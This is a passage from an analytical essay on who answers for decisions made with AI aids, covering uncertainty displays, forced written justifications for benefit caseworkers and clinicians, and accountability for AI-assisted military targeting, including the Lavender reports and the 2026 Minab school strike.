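Recent studies of language models have found similar results. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step in the reasoning, and some saw uncertain words highlighted in red. The highlighting made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step made people check less for themselves, such as by searching the web. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

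A single score for the whole answer lowered participants' confidence in their own answers without making them agree with the model more. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) also found that people felt less confident when a forecast included its uncertainty, and that their confidence was not significantly related to their performance. Lower confidence could be useful if it leads a caseworker to recheck the file, but it isn't the same as feeling responsible for the decision. These experiments measured accuracy, reliance or confidence, and none measured how responsible people felt, so they can't show whether a display makes anyone more answerable.

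### Does a number remove the cover?

Showing a score as a frequency should make it harder to use as an excuse. If the ministry's own screen shows that 14 in 100 flagged claims are fraudulent, neither a caseworker who refuses one nor her manager can plead that the system had identified a fraudster. The number also protects a caseworker who clears a flagged claim that later turns out to be fraudulent, because she can point out that most flagged claims are honest.

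The closest test of this comes from medicine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people judged, as jurors, a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or another abnormality. In the brain-bleed case, half of the jurors found the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed the bleed, compared with nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

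Other jurors also learned the AI's error rate. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that some were told that 1% of its all-clears were wrong, and others that 50% of its alarms were false. When jurors knew the 1% figure, the share who blamed a radiologist for agreeing with the AI's mistaken all-clear fell from a half to a third. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* reports that when jurors knew the 50% figure, the share who blamed a radiologist for contradicting a correct alarm fell from 72.9% to 48.8%.

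These shares can stand in for F, the blame for following wrong advice, and O, the blame for overriding right advice. If overriding takes no effort, the threshold is 72.9/(50 + 72.9) without the error rates and 48.8/(33.3 + 48.8) with them, or about 0.59 in both cases. Disclosing the error rates reduced both kinds of blame by about a third, so the threshold stayed the same. This comparison is rough, because it combines two very different error rates. Still, it counts against the idea that showing uncertainty always removes a user's protection from blame. Jurors were more forgiving of a radiologist who relied on an all-clear once they knew that all-clears were rarely wrong, which seems fair.

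The study included no radiologist who acted on a false alarm, as a caseworker does when she refuses an honest claim because of a flag. Jurors would probably judge the caseworker more harshly if they knew that 86% of flags were wrong, but this is untested. Still, the result gives a vendor or a ministry a reason to understate error rates, so someone independent should check them.

### Rounding up, disclaimers and vague doubt

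People may turn the number back into a label. A caseworker who sees 14% next to a red triangle may remember only the triangle, and a colleague who receives the file may see only "flagged", as Dutch officials saw only a high risk score. Adding a number can also increase trust in the tool. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants rated a system as more accurate after using a version that displayed its confidence levels. The ministry can leave out the red triangle, add that 86 in 100 people flagged like this were honest, and keep that sentence with the file.

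An AI's overall accuracy is harder to use than a probability for the specific case. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet with its help they answered only 49.8% of questions correctly. They had no easy way to tell which of its answers to accept.

Disclaimers such as "AI can make mistakes" have the same weakness, and they help the vendor blame the user, much like the label "investigative lead only" in policing. But they can help. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested 400 people on logic questions and on guessing the number of beans in a jar. Each person answered alone, then saw advice from a language model and answered again. Some of the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. On the logic questions, people who had first disagreed with the model switched to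 its wrong answers 56% of the time without the reminder and 44% with it. With the reminder, they also followed its correct advice slightly more often. Highlighting uncertain words, a more specific signal, did not significantly improve the balance between rejecting wrong advice and following correct advice.

The reminder had no such benefit in the bean task, and it didn't significantly improve accuracy in either task. Participants saw it at most four times. A caseworker with 40 claims a day would see it more than 8,000 times a year, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it. A disclaimer is easy to include, but the ministry shouldn't count it as a safeguard unless it still changes decisions after months of use. The ministry certainly shouldn't use it to argue that a caseworker had fair warning about a particular flag.

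Vague expressions of doubt can also become an excuse. If the screen shows "possible fraud", an official can later claim that it meant 60% when defending a refusal, or 5% when defending a payment. *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment* (Piercey, 2009) reports an accounting experiment in which people who had a reason to reach a particular conclusion gave more biased estimates in words than in numbers, yet felt the verbal estimates were easier to justify. They could redefine a phrase such as "somewhat possible" if things went badly.

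Numbers don't stop people from making excuses, however. In *Ambiguity and excuse-driven behavior in charitable giving*, a laboratory experiment, people used uncertainty as an excuse to give less, and did so about as much when they knew the odds as when they didn't. A caseworker who wants to refuse could tell herself that 14% is still a real risk, but other people can use the number to hold her accountable.

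To make that possible, the ministry should decide in advance what each probability allows. At 14%, a caseworker might ask for a payslip or phone an employer, but not stop a payment or refuse a claim. The head of claims operations should be responsible for that rule, since she is already responsible for the threshold. But the ministry can hold caseworkers to the rule only if they saw the probability. For the woman with the back injury, the log entry under "Uncertainty shown" was "None", so the caseworker could fairly reply that nobody had said how often the flags were wrong.

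## Requiring decision-makers to give their own reasons

If 86 in 100 people flagged like this claimant are honest, a caseworker who wants to refuse her needs a reason to think she is one of the other 14. Forced justification requires caseworkers to write their own reasons before a decision can take effect, so citing the system's flag should no longer be enough.

Whether requiring a reason works depends on how the ministry sets up the requirement. It can ask for the reason before or after the caseworker sees the flag, and for every decision or only for overrides. The caseworker can write in her own words or pick from a menu. Her manager, an appeals officer or the claimant might read the reason, or nobody might. Many hospital drug alerts use the least demanding version, a menu that appears only when a doctor overrides the alert.

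### Why asking only about overrides strengthens the shield

When an organization requires reasons only for overriding the AI, a caseworker who follows a mistaken fraud flag leaves no reasoning for anyone to question. If she clears the claim instead, she has to write an explanation that her manager can bring up later if the claim turns out to be fraudulent.

The earlier formula shows how much this matters to someone who only wants to protect herself. If r is the effort of justifying a decision to follow the flag, and c is still the effort of overriding it, she overrides only if

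q > (O + c − r)/(F + O)

With writing a reason set at 5 units of effort, the possible rules compare as follows:

| Reasons required for | F | O | Threshold for overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding only | 40 | 100 | 0.75 |
| Both decisions | 40 | 100 | 0.71 |
| Following only | 40 | 100 | 0.68 |
| Both decisions, with equal blame | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |

Requiring a reason whether the decision-maker follows or overrides a flag hardly helps, because she would still follow a flag she thought was 70% likely to be wrong. For paperwork alone to lower her threshold for overriding to 50%, following the flag would have to take 30 units more effort than overriding it, or six times the effort of writing one reason. Blaming her equally for both kinds of error would lower the threshold to 50% directly.

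Written reasons can still help in ways the table leaves out. If someone reads them, a poor reason for following a flag may raise F. Writing may also make the caseworker reconsider whether the flag is right, which changes q.

A trial with doctors shows that requiring reasons only for overrides can push people strongly towards the recommended choice. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the trial's protocol, describes an alert for doctors who ordered antibiotics for colds and similar infections. The alert asked doctors who persisted to type a reason, which colleagues would see in the patient's record. If they left it blank, the record would state that they had given no justification. In 2016, Meeker and colleagues published the results from 47 practices. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% with this alert, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control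 practices.

Requiring doctors to justify prescribing antibiotics for colds was a good use of the method, because antibiotics don't cure colds. But people feel pressure to avoid whichever choice they have to explain, so having to explain only overrides could push caseworkers to follow a tool whose flags are usually wrong. Kentucky's rule for bail judges also required an explanation for only one choice.

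A newer trial applies the method to a machine-learning score. Its protocol, *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges*, published in May 2026, covers patients whom a model rates at elevated risk of overdose. Doctors must justify starting such a patient on opioids, prescribing a high dose, or combining opioids with benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. The protocol contains no results. The harm to look for is untreated pain in patients the model wrongly rates as high-risk, because doctors must justify prescribing a drug but not withholding it.

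### When having to answer improves judgment

In a 1999 review of the experiments on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. That person should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and care more about how people reached a judgment than about which judgment they reached.

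People who must explain a decision tend to move towards what their audience wants if they know what that is, and to defend what they have done if they learn of the requirement only after deciding. Tetlock told Julie Beck of *The Atlantic* that accountability almost always influences decisions, "but it's not always good". A review by Hall (2015) cites research linking accountability to more age stereotyping and to flawed performance evaluations.

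*Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which advertising professionals took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable, even when other information was more accurate. A caseworker could likewise write carefully argued refusals to suit a manager who has a savings target. An appeals officer outside the claims department would be a better person than the manager to read the caseworker's reasons, as long as staff can't guess which outcome she prefers.

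Accountability can also reduce automation bias, though the evidence is mixed. In *Automation*, Skitka gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid and gauges. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right, but on average they followed 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. In a related experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer such errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

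With professional pilots, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to performance in simulated flights. This may be because pilots already expect to answer for every flight. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

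Judging people by results has advantages too. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, people who had to answer for the accuracy of their predictions did better than those who had to answer for their methods. But forecasters eventually find out whether they were right. The ministry rarely learns that a claimant it refused was honest, while a fraudster it paid may later be caught. Judging caseworkers by results would therefore mostly punish overrides. Until the ministry checks refusals as thoroughly as payments, it should ask how caseworkers reached their decisions.

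### Making people think about the recommendation

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing, which means making people stop and think. They asked 199 people to improve pictured meals by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

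When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time if they had to pause first. The pause raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people without any AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the pause recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Over all the questions, including those where the AI was right, the pause made no significant difference to accuracy. Choosing first did not work significantly better than waiting. The experiment supports some kind of pause, but it doesn't show that recording a first judgment is the best kind.

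In a newer experiment, reported in *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students at an American university eight AI suggestions for improving a short proposal the students had written. Four suggestions had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fake references. In the main comparison, 65 students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while 64 also had to write a brief reason each time.

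Students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% among those who didn't. The two groups accepted sound suggestions about equally often (86% with reasons, 81% without). Requiring a separate decision on each suggestion made little difference by itself. Among students who decided separately but didn't have to write reasons, 31% accepted all eight suggestions, almost the same as the 32% in another group that could accept everything at once.

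This is good evidence that writing reasons can change q. The exercise was anonymous and ungraded, so it can't show what happens when people fear blame. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than usual, and asking for a reason may have hinted to students that something was wrong. But students didn't reject more of the sound suggestions, as they probably would have if they were only responding to a hint.

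The reasons were often poor. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", or repeated the AI's claims about their benefits. Of those who rejected the invented theory, only 14 mentioned that it might be false. Another 18 objected only that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. These 18 made the right decision, but their reasons would have led them to reject a genuine theory that challenged their view.

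### What doctors enter when they override an alert

Hospitals have years of experience with requiring clinicians to give reasons for overriding medication alerts. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.2 million overridden alerts from two Saudi hospitals. For 38% of them, no reason was selected from the menu. For another 43%, the entry was "Physician Approved Override", which only restates what happened. Clinicians typed their own text for fewer than one in 200 alerts, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

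Yet when pharmacists checked a sample of 307 overrides, they judged 79% appropriate. Doctors can make a good decision and still give a worthless reason for it. The system produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered for an inpatient, so doctors could hardly have written a thoughtful answer to each. A ministry that flags too many claims should expect worthless reasons too, however strictly it words the rule.

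A plausible reason can also be untrue. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who most often overrode drug-interaction alerts at a group of American practices. The reason clinicians chose most often from the menu was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. Of the 121 appropriate overrides that gave this reason, clinicians had done the monitoring in only 43. They could record a responsible-sounding plan, and the software let the prescription through whether or not they followed it.

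Some people also avoid giving a real reason. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors could accept the advice, give a reason for overriding it, or choose "remind me next visit", which required no reason. They overrode 60% of the 1,243 alerts and postponed 15%. Samal and colleagues think doctors may have postponed alerts because they lacked time or wanted to get around the requirement. One doctor typed only "x" as a reason. In four cases, doctors apparently ordered a drug by mistake from an alert in which the order was ticked by default.

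The ministry's software probably has similar ways to avoid deciding a claim, such as marking it "pending" or passing it to a colleague. A claimant whose file stays pending gets neither money nor an explanation. The ministry should count these cases and require a reason for any still open after a fixed date.

### When software can write the reason

Nonsense such as "CCCC" is easy to spot, but a caseworker can now give a language model the claim form and the flag and ask it to explain why she should refuse. Within seconds she could have a fluent paragraph that cites the right dates and documents, and an appeals officer couldn't tell from it whether she had considered the claim at all. The temptation is realistic, since 46% of the students in the writing experiment said they had used AI while drafting the proposal itself.

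Forbidding this would not be enough, because she could repeat the tool's explanation sincerely. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, asked 165 people in Russia to judge moral dilemmas. Some first heard answers that went against the usual local view, either from six actors posing as participants or from recordings they believed were a live AI. The recorded answers moved people's judgments about as much as the unanimous group did when they included a sentence or two of reasoning, but much less when they gave no reasons.

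People under pressure from the group often only pretended to agree. Their spoken answers differed from what they wrote privately in 56% of cases, compared with 2.6% among people who heard the AI's reasons. In interviews, some of those who heard the AI's reasons said the decision had been entirely their own.

Venerina and colleagues' results suggest that a caseworker who reads "main factor: undeclared income" before writing her justification may adopt that reason without noticing where it came from. The ministry should hide the tool's explanation until she has written her own. The researchers didn't ask participants to write justifications, though, and the interviews were only illustrative.

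### Checking that a person did the thinking

One remedy is to have the caseworker record a first judgment before she sees the output, as in the invented log. If she also had to write a sentence explaining that judgment, an appeals officer could ask what changed her mind. Recording her judgment first prevents her from copying the flag, but she might enter "pay" every time to save effort, or ask another AI program for a first judgment. She might also stick to her first answer when the flag is right.

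Another option is to require a fact that the model did not supply. The tool flagged the woman with the back injury because of an entry in the income register, so repeating that entry would not count. The caseworker would need a payslip, for example, or a note of a call to the employer. This resembles Detroit's rule that police need evidence beyond a face-recognition match. If the caseworker can't find such a fact, she has only the flag and shouldn't refuse.

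The log lists the model's inputs, so software can check whether the fact is new, but a person has to judge whether it is relevant. A language model with access to the whole file could also find such a fact for her. Even then, the claimant would have something specific to dispute, which a reason code or a fluent summary of the flag might not provide.

Oral questioning is the remedy that is hardest to hand over to software. An appeals officer could choose a few recent decisions at random and ask the caseworker, with the file open but her written reasons hidden, what she checked and what would have changed her mind. Staff should know in advance that this may happen. The officer should ask about cleared claims as well as refusals, and should not reveal his own view of the decision. The questioning has to happen within a day or two of the decision, because a caseworker who handles many claims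 will soon forget the details and may invent a reason in good faith. Some people who decided well will still explain themselves badly under questioning.

No experiment cited here compares these remedies. For refusals of flagged claims, requiring an independent fact seems best, because it protects the claimant even if the caseworker gave the matter little thought. Oral questioning is better for finding out whether staff are thinking, and a small sample is enough. A first judgment is mainly useful for measurement, as in the log.

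### Time and defensive writing

In the writing experiment, excluding students who simply accepted everything, those who had to give reasons took a median of about five minutes over the eight suggestions, compared with two minutes for those who didn't. That is only about 22 seconds more per suggestion, but a benefit claim needs a fuller answer. If that answer takes three minutes, the ministry will finish six fewer claims a day. If the appeals officer also questioned each of the 12 caseworkers about two decisions a month, for ten minutes per decision, this would take four hours of the officer's time and four hours of the caseworkers' combined time each month.

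*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that agencies could require people to give their own reasons for the highest-stakes decisions. The ministry might ask for a full reason when a caseworker refuses a flagged claim and one line when she clears it. Following the flag would then take slightly more work than overriding it, which is reasonable when 86% of flags are wrong. Asking for too much also has risks, and *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which cognitive forcing worsened automation bias or added to doctors' alert fatigue.

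Decision-makers can also give vaguer reasons when they fear criticism from later readers. In *How decontextualised risk information affects clinicians’ understanding of risk and uncertainty*, a British family doctor worried about what would happen if a patient with a recorded risk score of five developed sepsis. The patient might have become just as ill without the score, but anyone reviewing the record "would have something to say about that". A caseworker with the same worry has a reason to write that she "considered all the available evidence", which is hard to disprove but doesn't explain the decision to the claimant.

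The ministry can test whether written reasons are specific enough by removing the names from ten of them and asking a colleague to match them to the ten files. If she can't, the reasons are too general. The appeals officer could also return any reason that would fit almost every claim, and block the refusal until the caseworker rewrites the reason. If the claimant already receives the benefit, payments should continue in the meantime so that the claimant doesn't lose income because the caseworker's reason was vague.

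## Targeting: fast approvals and the Minab school strike

A benefits ministry can delay a refusal until the caseworker gives a proper reason, and it can repay a claimant it wrongly refused. Officers who approve air strikes may have less time than the caseworker, and no appeal can undo their mistakes. Armed forces also keep most of their records secret, so outsiders have to work out who was responsible from leaks, official statements and satellite photographs.

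### How a building becomes a target

Armed forces usually choose fixed targets such as bases long before they attack them. In the United States, intelligence analysts enter a site in a database with its location and what they believe it is for. Planners at a regional command select sites from the database for a target list. Other analysts then vet the intelligence, and military lawyers check whether an attack would be legal. Planners choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians nearby, and a commander approves the strike.

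In the Semafor news article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) describes another check, in which reviewers look at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask to have software compare old and new satellite images.

These steps protect civilians only if someone rechecks the evidence. If the database lists a school as part of a naval base, a lawyer may correctly advise that a naval base is a lawful target. Several people can approve the strike this way without any of them checking whether the listing is right. Similarly, a witness at a police line-up may only repeat the software's finding that two faces look alike.

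The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the Pentagon, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program. It can suggest targets, rank them and recommend munitions, and it uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. According to Albergotti, it condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. Pentagon officials stress that Maven doesn't select or remove targets independently and that commanders make the decisions, as The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports. That makes it a decision aid, but faster planning also leaves less time in which someone might notice a mistake.

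### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli news outlets, published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 of them. One officer said staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

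According to the officers, the army knew from checking a sample that about 10% of the names were wrong. Some were police or civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants. Others shared a militant's name or had his old phone. Checking for a man's voice would catch almost none of these errors. If the 10% rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

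One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could get through 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. If she spent 45 minutes on each, as the invented ministry allows for a benefit claim, she would need almost 14 years.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said it is not a list of people the army may attack. The military's procedure requires analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the definitions in international law and Israeli directives.

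The two sides disagree about what the software does, but their accounts of the procedure may both be true, because an army can require an independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on it. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders can't check their account without a record of how long reviewers spent and what they opened. If their account is accurate, an officer who rubber-stamped a name is still accountable for that, but the commanders who accepted a 10% error rate and a 20-second check made the decisions that affected every name on the list.

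### What is established about Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Staff had heard that the war had begun and were calling parents to collect their children.

Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. In April the local prosecutor lowered Iran's official total from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child. Some news outlets still report 175 or more. The Airwars figure is the most reliable because the group's researchers matched names against independent sources.

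The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show both in one compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). By 2018, satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

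The evidence that the United States fired the missiles is strong. Footage showed a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran is not known to have. But President Trump at first blamed Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command (CENTCOM), the American command for the region, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In June Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose", according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). In July he suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the school could be "AI generated". The American government has still not formally accepted responsibility.

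Accounts differ on whether two or three missiles hit the site and on what the planners thought was there. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building itself was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile. According to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Most American accounts mention only an old database entry for the base, though the two explanations could both be true.

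### What unnamed officials say went wrong

Most of the public evidence about the cause comes from anonymous officials. They told reporters that a database run by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still listed the school as part of the base. Just Security, a law and policy site, recounts that CENTCOM officers reportedly prepared coordinates from that entry without checking it against current images. The entry may have become outdated because the DIA had long given Iran's navy a lower priority than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea, according to The New York Times (2026).

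*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting that one analyst noticed the changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the main target database. The correction therefore never reached the people who planned the strike.

CNN's sources described a later chance to catch the mistake. The military's target-development platform repeatedly displayed warnings that staff needed to re-verify old intelligence, but senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes, according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

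In the weeks before the war, officials reportedly added hundreds of locations to lists of potential targets. American and Israeli forces then struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, although staff had prepared many of them in advance.

In September, Bloomberg described the Pentagon's unreleased review, citing officials involved in it. According to Erfan's summary of the article, investigators blamed outdated intelligence and imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered cuts that reduced the department's civilian-protection staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. CENTCOM's team shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-protection official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Even at 15 minutes per target, one person working ten hours a day would need 25 days to review 1,000 targets.

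Some CENTCOM staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it didn't do so for Minab. This is hard to reconcile with CNN's account of bypassed warnings. Perhaps the warnings covered old intelligence in general while staff expected a specific alert about the school, or perhaps the warnings appeared in a different program. The difference matters because a missing alert would suggest a problem with the software's design and with what staff believed about it, while a bypassed alert would suggest that the commander who dismissed it was at fault.

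### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon assigned the investigation to a general from outside CENTCOM, whom it has not named. The general submitted findings in April. In May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July, about two dozen Democratic senators demanded the complete, unredacted report and a plan to prevent a similar strike.

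Cohen reported that month that the military had also skipped part of its usual review. After a strike, it normally assesses the damage in three stages. The first two, which establish basic facts such as whether the weapon hit its target, were complete within a week. By early July, nobody had ordered the third, in which DIA analysts study all the relevant intelligence. CENTCOM had also restricted access to the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers, although other commanders, who were still launching strikes, could have learned from them.

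An American official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the delay after April came from examining failures that went back years. The DIA's own database was part of the problem, which is a reason to have someone else check the agency's work, but it doesn't explain why commanders couldn't see the interviews.

In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. It was still unreleased on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Until the Pentagon publishes it, the public has only officials' descriptions of its contents, and those officials may have their own reasons for stressing one cause over another.

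### Blaming people, software or the process

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed humans. They thought the base was probably on a list that CENTCOM had compiled over decades, and that analysts had missed both the changes in satellite images and the public information about the school. If so, the mistake could have happened without AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. Both accounts could be true if Maven took the site from the old list.

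The problem with this explanation is that it points to the analysts. Albergotti writes of the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study photographs. If the 2019 note exists, at least one of them did the job properly, and the organization lost the correction. Blaming analysts as a group would put them in Elish's moral crumple zone. It would protect Palantir, as well as the people who left the two systems unconnected, ordered more than 1,000 targets for the first day and cut the civilian-protection team to one person.

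Retired general David Petraeus made a narrower claim in October, saying he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since American procedure requires it. But a commander's approval doesn't show whether the commander had enough time or current evidence.

Bloomberg's account of overreliance on AI can protect the same senior officials, because it describes a mistake by the people using Maven, and the obvious remedies are training and better software. Yet staff who have minutes for work that used to take hours have little choice but to rely on the tool. And if commanders bypassed warnings about old data, calling this overreliance on AI would be misleading, because they ignored the software's correct warnings. In Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blames AI, but the findings his article describes also include old intelligence and staff cuts, decisions that named officials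 could be asked to justify.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". SCHUFA similarly claims that it only supplies information to lenders. Palantir may well be right that it isn't responsible for the database. But after the strike, it added functions that re-check the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The check was therefore technically possible, and someone should explain why Maven didn't have it earlier. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and therefore don't get them.

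In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) argues that the fault lies in how the Defense Department selects targets, whether or not AI was involved. The department had adopted a plan in 2022 to reduce civilian harm and hired about 166 people to carry it out. Under Hegseth, it scrapped the policies and eliminated the posts. Crootof also points out that studies of Afghanistan attributed half of all civilian harm incidents to misidentification, so officials knew these people were there to prevent that mistake.

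Crootof's explanation fits the reported facts best. It accounts for the lost note, the bypassed warnings and the missing reviewers, and it would hold even if Maven had played no part. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) makes the compatible argument that AI amplifies failures already built into targeting and makes them routine. But "the process failed" can also become a blame shield if nobody asks who designed the process. At Minab, that would mean asking at least four people to explain themselves: the official responsible for keeping the database current, the commander who bypassed the warnings, whoever set the number of targets for the first day, and Hegseth, who ordered the staff cuts.

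Armed forces avoided such questions before they had AI. Crootof lists American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. The US government called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake". In 1988 the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Two explanations of the shootdown cover only the crew's errors. O'Connor writes that investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. Crootof blames automation bias, because the crew trusted a display that labelled the airliner as a fighter jet despite data to the contrary.

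### The commander's duty to verify

Under Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The duty to verify targets is similar to the duty to inquire that Huq derives from the Tameside case.

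"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. The United States holds that a commander should be judged on the information reasonably available at the time, without hindsight. This standard protects an officer who has seconds to respond to a rocket launcher much more than it protects the planners of the Minab strike, because the base had been there for years and was not going to move. Albergotti notes that an internet search could have revealed the school, and that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

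Article 57 applies to people who plan an attack as well as those who approve it. A planner who sets a pace that makes verification impossible therefore shouldn't be able to argue that verification wasn't feasible. A court might disagree if the pace had a military purpose, such as destroying air defences before their crews could react. But that purpose is a weak reason for planners to hurry checks on a building they could have struck a day later.

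Under another article of the protocol, a school is presumed to be civilian if there is doubt about its use. A database that lists the school as a naval base, with no sign of uncertainty, removes that doubt. This is one reason warnings about stale data matter legally, since a commander who has seen one can no longer claim to have had no reason to check.

The UN mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report* that the mission found the United States had acted "wilfully", meaning recklessly, and that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". The mission didn't find that anyone set out to kill children. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, and a White House spokesperson said that only Iran had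 committed war crimes in the conflict. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that the mission's report isn't legally binding.

Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, but some earlier tribunals accepted recklessness. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court. Crootof thinks people who didn't act wilfully shouldn't face criminal liability, but she warns that this lets those accused of recklessness escape it by arguing that accidents happen in war. A commander who expects that argument to succeed expects little blame for following a bad recommendation, so F in the caseworker's formula is low. Re-checking hundreds of targets makes c high. Crootof proposes compensating civilians harmed by accidents, which would give governments a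 reason to prevent accidents without anyone having to prove a crime.

Human Rights Watch (2026) wants the United States to publish its findings and discipline or prosecute those responsible. It also argues that militaries should not base targeting decisions "solely" on automated recommendations. That rule would probably not have prevented the strike because, as with face recognition, an organization can satisfy it by adding a person who looks at the same bad information.

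### Whether the tools make strikes more accurate

The military argument for these tools is that they help people find and use information they would otherwise miss. Cooper said in March that AI let American leaders "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy could react. The Minab strike gives this argument some support, because software could have compared the 2013 and 2018 images, searched for the school's name and found the analyst's note in the other system. Albergotti thinks AI probably would not have made the analysts' mistake.

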